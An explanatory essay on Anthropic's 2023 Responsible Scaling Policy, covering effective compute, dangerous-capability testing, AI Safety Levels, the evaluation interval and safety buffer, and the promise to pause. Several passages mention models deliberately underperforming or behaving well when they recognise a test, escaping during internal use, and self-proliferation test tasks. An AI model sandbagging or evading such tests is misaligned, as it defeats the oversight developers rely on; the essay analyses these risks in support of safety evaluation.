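# Risk assessments at every fourfold increase in effective training compute, and the promise to pause when safeguards are not ready

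## Training compute, dangerous-capability tests and the idea of conditional scaling

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers the catastrophic risks of its own work. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every time the "effective compute" of their training grew fourfold, and to pause training or hold back a release if its safeguards were not ready for the abilities the tests found. Other developers followed with similar policies. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 and again in February 2026, when it withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally. Developers paused some of their work later in 2026, for other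 reasons.

The 2023 scheme was an attempt to ensure that a developer's ability to scale never outran its safety procedures. It relied on a measure of training compute and on tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

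*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for counting training operations. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for working out the correction. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In October 2023, a US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 800,000 times as much. Only a handful of developers had models that approached it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

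Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know what more compute buys. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's cross-entropy loss on text it had not seen. The loss is an average prediction error: the less probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. It fell along a smooth curve. When the researchers divided compute well between model size and data, the curve had the form

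$$L(C) = (C_c/C)^{0.050}$$

where *C* is training compute and *C_c* is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. Fourfold compute multiplies the loss by 4 to the power of −0.050, or 0.93, a reduction of about 7 percent. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute, if the curve held that far. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size.

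Relations of this kind are called scaling laws, but they are regularities that researchers found by experiment, and no inviolable principle guarantees them, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out. Later work revised the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and data, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question. The regularity was nevertheless enough for a developer to estimate a model's average error before paying to train it.

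### Effective compute

A raw count of training FLOP understates progress because methods also improve. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring the compute that a fixed baseline method would need to reach the same performance. Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then a second with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a new method that reaches any given loss with half the operations. The old method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the second model, so effective compute has grown fourfold even though training compute has only doubled.

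Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined the term in much this way and proposed to track it through model performance, for instance through the loss on a test set. The developer plots the baseline method's loss against compute, measures the new model's loss, and finds how much compute the baseline would have needed to match it. Because the curve is flat, the estimate is sensitive to small differences in loss. On the 2020 fit, a loss that is 1 percent lower corresponds to about 22 percent more effective compute. How to measure effective compute in practice was disputed in the following years.

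### What a dangerous-capability test can establish

A dangerous-capability test (also "evaluation") measures how well a model performs at tasks that matter for causing serious harm. Developers need such tests because they can't tell from a model's loss whether it could help somebody build a weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separated these tests from alignment evaluations, which assess whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. The paper listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is the ability to break out of a local environment and keep copies running elsewhere. ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

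The most informative test of whether a model could help someone make and release a biological weapon would be a controlled experiment with human participants. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes one in which reasonably talented people without relevant expertise try to produce and release a particular weapon with a model's help, while a control group tries with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this experiment, because a successful participant would have made and released a weapon. Researchers can instead have participants do analogous laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most often, they just ask the model questions about biology or chemistry.

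Answering such questions is easier than guiding a novice through the actual work, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to give that guidance. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to guide a novice, and may only have memorised similar questions from its training data.

A reassuring test result holds only if the testers got the best out of the model. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and it includes finding better prompts, fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrower set of examples) and giving it tools. GPT-3 is the standard cautionary example. Shevlane and colleagues recall that it had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly.

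Safety training can also produce false negatives, as Anthropic warned, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can fail a test it could otherwise pass. Someone who stole the weights could probably remove the refusals with inexpensive fine-tuning. A model that recognised the test and deliberately behaved well would be a harder problem, and Shevlane and colleagues gave that possibility as one reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone.

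When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, it therefore means that the testers did not find the ability with the methods and budget they had. The result doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could yet establish one. More effort makes a negative result more credible but not conclusive. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

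### Why test while a model is still growing

Developers cannot forecast dangerous abilities as well as they forecast loss, because scaling laws describe an average over a vast range of text and a specific skill can change quite differently from that average. If they could, they could settle most questions about risk and safeguards before a training run began. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes smooth improvement in general performance alongside abrupt improvement on particular tasks. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) says that a laboratory that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box". The laboratory can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can say little about which ones or what preparations they will require. The interim report gives the example of adding large numbers, which models began to do accurately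 at a certain scale when prompted to calculate step by step.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) argues that many of these apparent jumps come from sparse data. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep curve will look like a sudden jump. When the researchers included more models in between, abilities that earlier work had classed as unpredictable followed an S-shaped curve, and they could predict its upper part from models that still performed poorly.

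This is good evidence against the strongest claims of unpredictability, but it is of limited help to a safety team. To make the same kind of forecast for weapons advice, the team would need a sound test of weapons advice and results on it from many weaker models. Even if an ability rises smoothly, the rise can be steep enough that most of it happens between two widely spaced tests, so a developer that tests rarely may detect a dangerous ability too late.

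Testing only before release would also miss some risks. Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from possessing it. Somebody may steal the weights, or the model may escape during internal use. Containment risks begin during training, so Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying weaker models before a large training run and then testing at regular intervals during it, with the option of pausing the run.

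Anthropic's chief executive made the same case to governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous new ability, such as supersonic speed. Anthropic chose to test its AI models at every fourfold increase in compute, with the tests designed to trigger a warning somewhat below the capability level that worried it.

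### Conditional scaling

A dangerous-capability test has no effect unless someone has decided what to do about a bad result. ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, had been working on that question during 2023. ARC Evals published its account on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. According to the acknowledgements, Christiano supplied much of the intellectual content. Anthropic also credited him and ARC Evals with the framework behind its policy. In December, ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit called METR.

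METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those measures improve. A good policy lists the limits, the protections each limit requires, the tests that give early warning, and the developer's response if protections fall behind, up to and including a pause. It also gives outsiders some way to check that the developer is following it.

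The post uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would have to ensure that no user could get such help from it and that nobody could steal the weights. The developer would not deploy the model, even internally, if it could not prevent users from getting this help. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

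METR used "scaling" to mean any growth in capability beyond what people had seen before, including growth from better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic likewise counted algorithmic improvements. A policy based only on raw FLOP would not have covered some of the capability growth it was meant to govern.

This conditional structure later became known as an "if-then commitment". The Carnegie Endowment primer gives its form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Much of the appeal is that people can agree to the same commitment whether they expect dangerous models next year or not for decades. For those who expect none for decades, it requires little beyond running the tests.

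METR stressed that the bargain depends on the tests being accurate. Nobody knew whether evaluators could build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. METR also foresaw that cautious developers might stop while reckless ones carried on. It suggested that a policy could let a developer continue in some such cases if the developer had exhausted other remedies and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

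In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an October 2023 post, Christiano guessed that very good responsible scaling policies, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He added in the comments that he was imagining international regulation alongside them. He thought voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation.

### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic organized its if-then commitments into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter handling for more dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant danger. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level and thought its competitors' models probably belonged there too.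 An ASL-2 model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use.

A model reached ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allowed. It also reached ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50 percent success rate over a list of tasks. Abilities that further work could bring out for less than 1 percent of the training cost counted as well. A commenter under Christiano's post who had helped draft the elicitation method stressed how demanding the details were. A model passed a task if it succeeded one time in ten, and testers were to spend about $1,000 of computing on each task.

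The term ASL-3 also referred to the safeguards that such a model needed. Anthropic would have to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. Before deployment, world-class experts would have to try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic used the same label for the safeguards and the models that required them until October 2024.

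The biosafety analogy does not hold at the highest levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas in 2023 nobody had built an ASL-4 model or could say with confidence what one would be like. Anthropic offered an early guess and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained a model at ASL-3.

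## September 2023: a test at every fourfold increase, with a sixfold safety buffer

In its policy, Anthropic used the AI Safety Levels to set out what its staff should look for and the Evaluation Protocol to set out when they should look. It admitted that it would be hard to guarantee that it would never train a model past a threshold. Developers train models in discrete sizes, unfinished models take effort to test, and serious tests are slow because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first. A training run can therefore carry a model past a dangerous level before anyone notices, which is called overshoot.

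Anthropic tried to prevent overshoot by allowing effective compute to grow at most fourfold between rounds of tests (the evaluation interval). It also meant to leave a sixfold safety buffer between the level at which a warning test triggers and the level that is dangerous.

### The protocol, step by step

Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the new model's abilities, including the likelihood that it would reach the next ASL. These forecasts were non-binding and were meant to inform executives and the board. In *Responsible Scaling*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with British government guidance and praised the pairing of forecasts with tests. A developer needs forecasts to act in time, but forecasting is hard. A test gives firmer evidence, though only once the ability exists.

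During training and fine-tuning, Anthropic would test for abilities of the next ASL after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar techniques that the compute rule could miss. Anthropic's definition of effective compute included better fine-tuning in principle, but the measure it suggested, loss on a test set, would not reflect a better prompt or a new tool.

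Testers could begin a round with a quick screening test, such as a multiple-choice quiz on some risk, and run a more thorough test only if the model scored well.

In the full tests, Anthropic was to use the best elicitation methods it knew of. The definition of an ASL-3 model limited the budget for this to 1 percent of the training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is up to $1 million of fine-tuning, prompting and tool-building. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, said in a May 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the first stage of training had historically taken perhaps 99 percent of the compute in many cases. In those cases, 1 percent is roughly what a developer spent on all its ordinary fine-tuning.

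Anthropic thought that removing a model's refusals would almost certainly cost less than this budget, so refusals were probably irrelevant to whether a model counted as ASL-3. Testers would run the autonomy tests on a version of the model trained to be as helpful as possible, to use a computer competently and to do similar tasks. A person would then read the transcripts to find out why the model had failed, since it might only have got stuck in a loop or stopped early.

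If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, training would pause.

### Why the buffer has to exceed the interval

Let *T* be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. With a sixfold buffer, the warning tests trigger at *T*/6. In the worst case, a model sits just under *T*/6 when Anthropic tests it. The tests don't trigger, and the compute rule requires no further test until effective compute has grown fourfold, to

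$$4 \times \frac{T}{6} \approx 0.67\,T$$

The next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute, when the model is still short of *T*. Effective compute can then grow by a further factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this slack so that training could safely continue during testing.

If the buffer were exactly fourfold, the model would reach *T* just as the next test began, and the developer would have to pause training during the test. If the buffer were smaller, a model could exceed *T* before the next test was due.

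The first test of a model over the trigger happens somewhere between *T*/6 and 0.67*T*, so effective compute can still grow by a factor of between 6 and 1.5 before it reaches *T*. If every position in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the remaining factor is 3 or more in half of all cases.

Under the 2020 scaling-law fit, the worst-case factor of 1.5 in effective compute corresponds to a difference of only about 2 percent in loss. A developer that tracks effective compute through loss therefore has to measure loss very precisely to know how much safety margin is left.

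### A 120-day training run

Suppose that the last tested model was just under the trigger, and that a new run will reach 16 times its effective compute in 120 days at constant speed. The new model catches up with the old one after 7.5 days. It reaches four times the old level on day 30, when the test is due, and six times the old level, which is the dangerous level *T*, on day 45. The testers therefore have 15 days to fine-tune a copy of the model, test it and report. If nobody intervened, the run would end at 2.7 times *T*.

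The slack is measured in compute, but testing takes time, so the same factor of 1.5 gives testers fewer days when the developer scales faster. The figures below assume that every run lasts 120 days and starts from the same position.

| Effective compute at the end of the run, relative to the last tested model | Day the fourfold test is due | Day the model reaches *T* | Days left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
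| 8 times | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 16 times | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 32 times | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 64 times | 7.5 | 11.25 | 3.75 |

Joseph told Wiblin that it would be "really scary" if the gap between the warning tests and the dangerous abilities amounted to a week of training. He said Anthropic had set its tests far enough from the dangerous abilities to leave some time to adjust. In the 16-fold run, the gap from the trigger level to *T* lasts 37.5 days, but 22.5 of them pass before the test on day 30. In the 64-fold run, the gap lasts a little over nine days.

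The three-month rule would not help in any of these runs. If the last tests took place on the day the 16-fold run began, the rule would not require new ones until around day 90, when the model was already at twice the dangerous level. Even in the eightfold run, the slowest, it would not require them until the day the model reached *T*, 30 days after the fourfold test was due.

Now suppose that Anthropic has misjudged its tests and the buffer is really threefold. In the 16-fold run, the model becomes dangerous on day 22.5, more than a week before the test. By day 30, its effective compute is a third above the dangerous level. If training continues during the 15 days of testing, it reaches twice that level by the time the testers report. Halting the run on day 30 would prevent further growth, but neither that nor faster testing would undo the overshoot. From day 22.5 onward, Anthropic would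 be holding weights that call for ASL-3 security, possibly without having that security in place.

### Other uses of the same slack

The 15 days assume that the tests reveal everything the model can do. If they understate its ability, the trigger moves closer to *T*. Let *B* be the buffer, *k* the evaluation interval, *g* the factor by which effective compute grows while the testers work, and *u* the factor by which the tests understate the model, also expressed in effective compute. A model then triggers the tests only when it reaches *u* times *T*/*B*. Following the worst case through as before, the developer avoids overshoot if

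$$k \times g \times u \le B$$

This condition follows from the scheme, though Anthropic did not write it out. With an interval of 4 and a buffer of 6, *g* times *u* can be at most 1.5. Longer testing and weaker elicitation both use up this allowance. If the tests understate the model by a factor of 1.2, growth during testing can be at most 1.25. In a run that again ends at 16 times the last tested model, that reduces the time available for testing from 15 days to 7.5.

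Errors in measuring the interval have a similar effect. If a 1 percent error in the loss hid 22 percent growth in effective compute, the developer would start its fourfold test on about day 37 of the original run instead of day 30 and have about eight days left.

It is easy to imagine tests understating a model's ability by this much. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model performed better when the prompt offered it a $300,000 tip for a better answer. They also cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, which thought the science of eliciting a model's maximum ability was in its earliest stages. Nobody has converted such gains into effective compute for the tests Anthropic proposed, so the value of *u* is unknown.

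Techniques that people discover after a test have the same effect as weak elicitation during it, since a thief could then get more out of the same model than the testers did. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published the post *RSPs are pauses done right* in October 2023. A commenter on it wrote that where misuse is the main risk, the testers' methods have to be as effective as anything people will come up with later.

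Hubinger thought that developers already knew in principle how to test capabilities effectively and only had to do it well. The commenter replied that they knew how to test what current elicitation methods could bring out, which is a weaker claim. Anthropic's text supports the commenter, since it promised only to use techniques close to the best Anthropic had. Anthropic also suggested that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training and elicitation.

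### Testing an unfinished model

In the 120-day example, the model tested on day 30 is a quarter of the way through its training. In practice, the developer saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, then fine-tunes and tests the copy while the main run continues.

A checkpoint can perform worse than a finished model that used the same amount of compute, because it has not been through the later fine-tuning stages, some of which are slow or expensive. Anthropic also warned that performance may not rise in proportion to compute in the middle of a run. One reason is that developers commonly make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training, and the error falls as they do so. Earlier checkpoints lack that improvement.

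If a checkpoint does as well on the tests as a finished model with two-thirds of its compute, *u* is 1.5, which uses up all the slack and leaves none for the time testing takes. For instance, a model at 1.4 times the trigger level would score like a finished model at 0.93 times that level and would pass. By the next fourfold test it would be at 5.6 times the trigger level, about 7 percent below *T* in effective compute.

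Anthropic promised to fine-tune and test models in the middle of training, and relied on the buffer to cover what those tests missed. It expected to improve the procedure later, perhaps by adjusting task difficulty to suit an unfinished model. At high safety levels, it might fully fine-tune every checkpoint. That would make *u* smaller but *g* larger, because testing would take longer while the main run continued.

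The Claude 3 models were the first to go through the procedure, and Joseph described the training team's experience to Wiblin. The team had to run the tests partway through training, and all its plans depended on the results. It didn't want to stop a run merely because nobody had scheduled the tests in time. Automated tests were fairly easy to run once built, but tests that needed people to work with the model could take much more work. Joseph also thought it important that the company's best researchers at getting performance out of models work on the tests, because a model could fail a test that it would have passed with slightly better elicitation. Those researchers are often the people a developer most wants working on its next model.

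### Whether ability grows smoothly with compute

The sixfold buffer depends on an assumption about how fast dangerous abilities rise with effective compute. The warning tests trigger at a level of ability below the dangerous one, and the faster the ability rises, the less compute it takes to get from one level to the other. Sixfold growth is about 2.6 doublings. If a dangerous ability rises twice as fast with each doubling as Anthropic assumed, the model covers the same distance in 1.3 doublings, or growth of only 2.4 times. The buffer would then be much smaller than the fourfold interval between tests, and in the 120-day run the model would become dangerous on about day 18.

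A commenter in a later copy of the *RSPs are pauses done right* discussion summed up the design as "run evals, have safety buffer, assume continuity". In a reply on the same page, the author, apparently Hubinger, accepted the assumption but argued that it was mild. He said that if developers keep applying their tests while the next model trains, some continuity in capabilities is enough to get them "pretty far". He thought only an extremely abrupt rise in capabilities would defeat the scheme, and that such a rise was unlikely. He also thought a developer could predict the next generation's abilities fairly well from the current one.

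"Some" is too weak a word for this scheme. The scheme works only if a model needs at least a fourfold increase in compute to get from the warning level to the dangerous one, and somewhat more if training continues during the tests. An ability could improve smoothly and still cross that gap with less compute. The reply also suggested a strict limit on how far a developer may scale its next generation beyond the models it has definitively found to be safe, which would rely less on catching the danger partway through. A run that ends at four times the compute of the last tested model never needs a fourfold test in the middle of training, and if the buffer really is sixfold, it ends below *T*.

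Hubinger expected dangerous abilities to correlate strongly, so that a test for one would warn of others. According to the reply, the same correlation also means they "could all come at you at once". A developer might then have to prepare several sets of safeguards within the same few weeks.

Another critic commenting on the post objected that Anthropic had not considered a model that skips a level or one that reaches the next level without detectable signs. The policy covered models that passed the next level during training, but that provision could take effect only once someone noticed that a model had done so.

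In 2024, Joseph conceded to Wiblin that the tests could fail if capabilities jumped suddenly or if a model deliberately underperformed. He hoped that weaker models would try to deceive their testers and fail, which would warn Anthropic before it trained a model that could succeed. In the policy, Anthropic had raised the possibility of concealment only for ASL-4 models, a category it had not yet defined.

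Anthropic also admitted that it did not know how much scaling would produce a model with significant risks, and saw a "real risk" that the next generation would qualify as ASL-3. This uncertainty was a good reason to test often, but it also means that Anthropic announced a buffer measured from *T* without knowing where *T* was.

### How to build a sixfold buffer into a test

Anthropic said that it had "aimed" for a sixfold buffer, which it tried to build into its autonomy tests. Testers would give the model tasks that were simpler precursors of surviving and spreading in the real world, and a human expert could complete each one in about two to eight hours. The policy listed five examples as placeholders. One was to build a program that spread copies of a language-model agent across poorly secured machines on a test network. Another was to add an administration page to Flask, a widely used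 web framework. Anthropic said that it had chosen a conservative threshold, half the tasks, to create the buffer.

It did not explain how it derived a sixfold buffer in compute from a threshold of half the tasks. Checking the figure would require knowing how the pass rate rises with effective compute, and at what point on that curve a model becomes able to spread on its own. Earlier, weaker models could supply part of the curve, but nobody could observe the dangerous end without training the kind of model that the scheme was meant to prevent. With only five tasks, the score can take just six values, and a model triggers the test when it goes from two passes to three.

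A model can also avoid triggering the test by chance. One success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task, because Anthropic expected that a developer could easily improve a 10 percent success rate. But a model with exactly that rate will fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. If it has the same rate on all five tasks, it has a 23 percent chance of passing fewer than three and not triggering the test.

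One such miss can use up the entire buffer. A model that goes undetected at 0.67*T* is not due for another compute-based test until 2.7*T*, which the run in the 120-day example reaches on its last day. The scheme can tolerate a missed warning only if the model was below *T*/4 at the time. Anthropic did intend to add and refine tasks before relying on the results, and having more tasks would reduce this kind of error.

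The tests for misuse were even less developed. Anthropic planned to work out who might attempt what kind of attack, then which abilities would make the attack significantly more likely, and finally which measurable signs would show that a model had those abilities or would gain them with further scaling. It began with biology and acknowledged disagreement at every stage, including over how much risk there already was and what increase would matter. Until people agree on what counts as dangerous, neither *T* nor a buffer of *T*/6 has a definite value.

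Anthropic nevertheless treated the buffer as something its staff could measure. Under the policy, a test was "overly conservative" if it triggered and the model turned out not to be close to the next level, meaning that the buffer was more than sixfold. Measuring the buffer proved a problem in 2024, when Anthropic first put the policy into practice.

### Why fourfold

Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for choosing fourfold. A reader asked about the interval under Hubinger's post, after another commenter had explained that the tests would include fine-tuning and would take place even during training. The reader accepted that proper tests took substantial effort, but worried that at very large scales a fourfold interval "could hide a lot". The reader would be very keen to know, for example, what a model still in training could do if it had three times the training compute of GPT-4. A copy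 of the thread from May 2024 shows no reply to the question.

If the last tested model was just under the trigger, a model with three times its effective compute is at half the dangerous level, provided the buffer really is sixfold. If the buffer is only threefold, that model has just reached the dangerous level, but the compute rule does not yet require a test.

A shorter interval requires more rounds of testing. A 256-fold growth in effective compute takes four rounds at a fourfold interval and eight at a twofold one. Anthropic found within about a year that testing every three months had crowded out more thorough tests and work on better methods, according to an excerpt quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

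Anthropic said in 2023 that the greater risks of higher levels might justify more frequent tests, and gave a test at every doubling as an example. In the 120-day run, the doubling test would fall on day 15 and leave 30 days before *T* instead of 15. Testing would also start in time if the buffer were really threefold, 7.5 days before the model became dangerous. But the next doubling comes on day 30, so if a thorough round takes more than 15 days, the testers have to begin a second round before finishing the first.

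## September 2023 to early 2024: the promise to pause and the dispute over it

Anthropic designed the interval and the buffer so that it would learn in time that a model was approaching a dangerous level. In version 1.0 of the policy, it also promised to stop scaling, or to hold back new releases, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the requirements of the relevant safety level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

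Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic worded the promise more strictly, saying it would pause training *before* a model's capabilities outstripped the containment measures in place. If a company stopped only after discovering that it had trained past a dangerous level, it would satisfy the "whenever" wording but would already have broken the stricter promise. Anthropic evidently thought such an overshoot was possible, because it wrote a procedure for one.

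### Pausing training and delaying deployment

Anthropic needed containment measures to go on training a model, and deployment measures to let anyone use it, including its own staff. For ASL-3, containment mostly meant security against theft. Anthropic also had to limit knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, and to define ASL-4 and tests for its warning signs. The deployment measures included attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, automatic detection of misuse, and records of prompts and answers kept for at least 30 days.

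If security is ready but the experts still get the model to help with a weapon, Anthropic may continue training but has to hold back the release. If the misuse filters work but criminals could probably steal the weights, Anthropic has to stop training, even if no customer has ever used the model. A delay in deployment costs the revenue from one model while staff can work on its successor, but a pause in training delays the successor too.

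*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic had something close to a responsible deployment policy, but argued that no developer had a responsible policy on which models to train. The argument is plainly right about ASL-4, because Anthropic had not yet decided on any containment measures for it. Anthropic had described the security required for ASL-3, but accepted a standard under which a state could still steal the weights at significant expense.

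### The response to a triggered test

If a warning test triggered, Anthropic would check whether it had already implemented the containment measures for the next level. If so, it would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause and investigate how dangerous the model really was. Anthropic planned for four possible findings.

The test might have raised a false alarm because the buffer was larger than intended. Anthropic would then build new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training. Any workable scheme needs a way to resume after a false alarm, because testers set warning tests to trigger early. But the people judging the alarm would work for the company whose training was paused, would not need anyone outside to agree, and had no established way to measure the buffer.

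If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and implemented its containment measures. Anthropic set no time limit on the pause. Its length would depend mainly on security work that had already begun if the model was approaching ASL-3, but on measures that Anthropic had only guessed at if it was approaching ASL-4. The company warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs.

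If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet to decide whether to delete the weights. They would then investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy, for instance by requiring more frequent tests. Deletion would prevent later theft but waste the money spent on the training run. Anthropic did not say how dangerous a model had to be before it would delete the weights.

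Finally, Anthropic might discover that testers had not brought out the full abilities of a model already on sale, and that the model could pass the warning tests. In that case, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed serious risks. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would rarely have to withdraw a model. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.

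This is the weakest part of the procedure, because weak elicitation uses up the buffer that Anthropic was relying on to avoid withdrawing the model. Closing the model to new customers also does not stop existing customers from misusing it.

### Making a pause affordable

Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training or delay a release for a long time. During a pause, it would work on the missing safeguards while its partners kept access to existing models, which had passed earlier tests. Revenue would continue at least until competitors released something better. Anthropic also promised to document and rehearse its safety procedures, including the pause.

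Anderson-Samways and colleagues valued this planning because delays could be expensive, and a company that has not prepared for the expense will be less willing to pause. They suggested that developers also allow for emergency pauses in their contracts with business customers. Anthropic did not specify in the policy how long it could afford to pause.

A member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was to make sure that Anthropic kept its commitments, and to report every quarter to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, pointing out any failures. The Trust had five members with no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company expected it to elect a majority of the board within four years. Paul Christiano, whose ideas underlay the policy, was one of the first trustees. Anthropic also planned a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance, but promised it only as part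 of reaching ASL-3.

### Who could change the promise

The board had to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy, but did not need its consent. Anthropic would publish any change before it took effect, but did not promise a minimum notice period. When it announced the policy, Anthropic described the commitments as its current best guess and said that rapid course correction would almost certainly be necessary.

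Amodei told the UK summit that the policy was a formal directive of the board, which was ultimately accountable to the Trust. Critics doubted that the Trust could restrain the company. In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, an online dialogue between two people who work on AI safety, one objected that a large enough majority of shareholders could override the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority required. A later commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum copy of the announcement, noted that the Trust had appointed only one director when it could have appointed three of the five, and that the policy required a pause only until somebody changed the policy.

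The promise barred Anthropic's staff from simply carrying on training after a warning, but its effect was limited because the board could lower the requirements as long as it did so in public. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that requiring board approval and publication ensured a deliberate decision, which was much better than nothing, though he would have preferred effective independent oversight.

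Anthropic also said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an emergency, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

This exception was narrower than the one METR had suggested, which covered any developer whose continued scaling created unacceptable risks. A commercial rival's lead would not by itself have met Anthropic's conditions. Anthropic also measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, so it could not call a model safe merely because a competitor already sold something as dangerous.

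Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, called METR's version a "white knight clause" that nullified commitments. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, an October 2023 post, he argued that no company considers itself the bad guy, so every company could use such a clause to justify racing ahead. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the clause. The more serious weakness in Anthropic's policy was the board's ordinary power to amend it, which did not require an emergency.

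### Why make the promise in advance

Deciding whether to pause is hardest once a dangerous model exists, because the developer has already spent the money, customers are waiting, and competitors may be close behind. A developer that decides earlier can set the conditions for a pause before it knows what it would have to give up. Evan Hubinger made a version of this argument in *RSPs are pauses done right*. The strictest conditions applied only to future models, and he thought companies and governments were much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than value they already had.

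This explains why companies readily make such a promise, but it also suggests that they will struggle to keep it. By the time the conditions apply, the future value has become present value. Suppose that breaking the promise would cost a company $500 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill. If a six-month pause would cost $100 million, the company has a financial reason to keep its word. If the company then grows until the same pause would cost $2 billion, it has a financial reason to break its word, unless doing so would now cost even more. Executives may still pause, but because they fear the model rather than because of the promise.

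Anthropic's financial planning and continued service lower the cost of a pause. Publishing the conditions makes the promise harder to break, because outsiders can see what the company said it would do. One participant in the 2023 dialogue said that a written policy also makes it easier for employees to object internally or blow the whistle.

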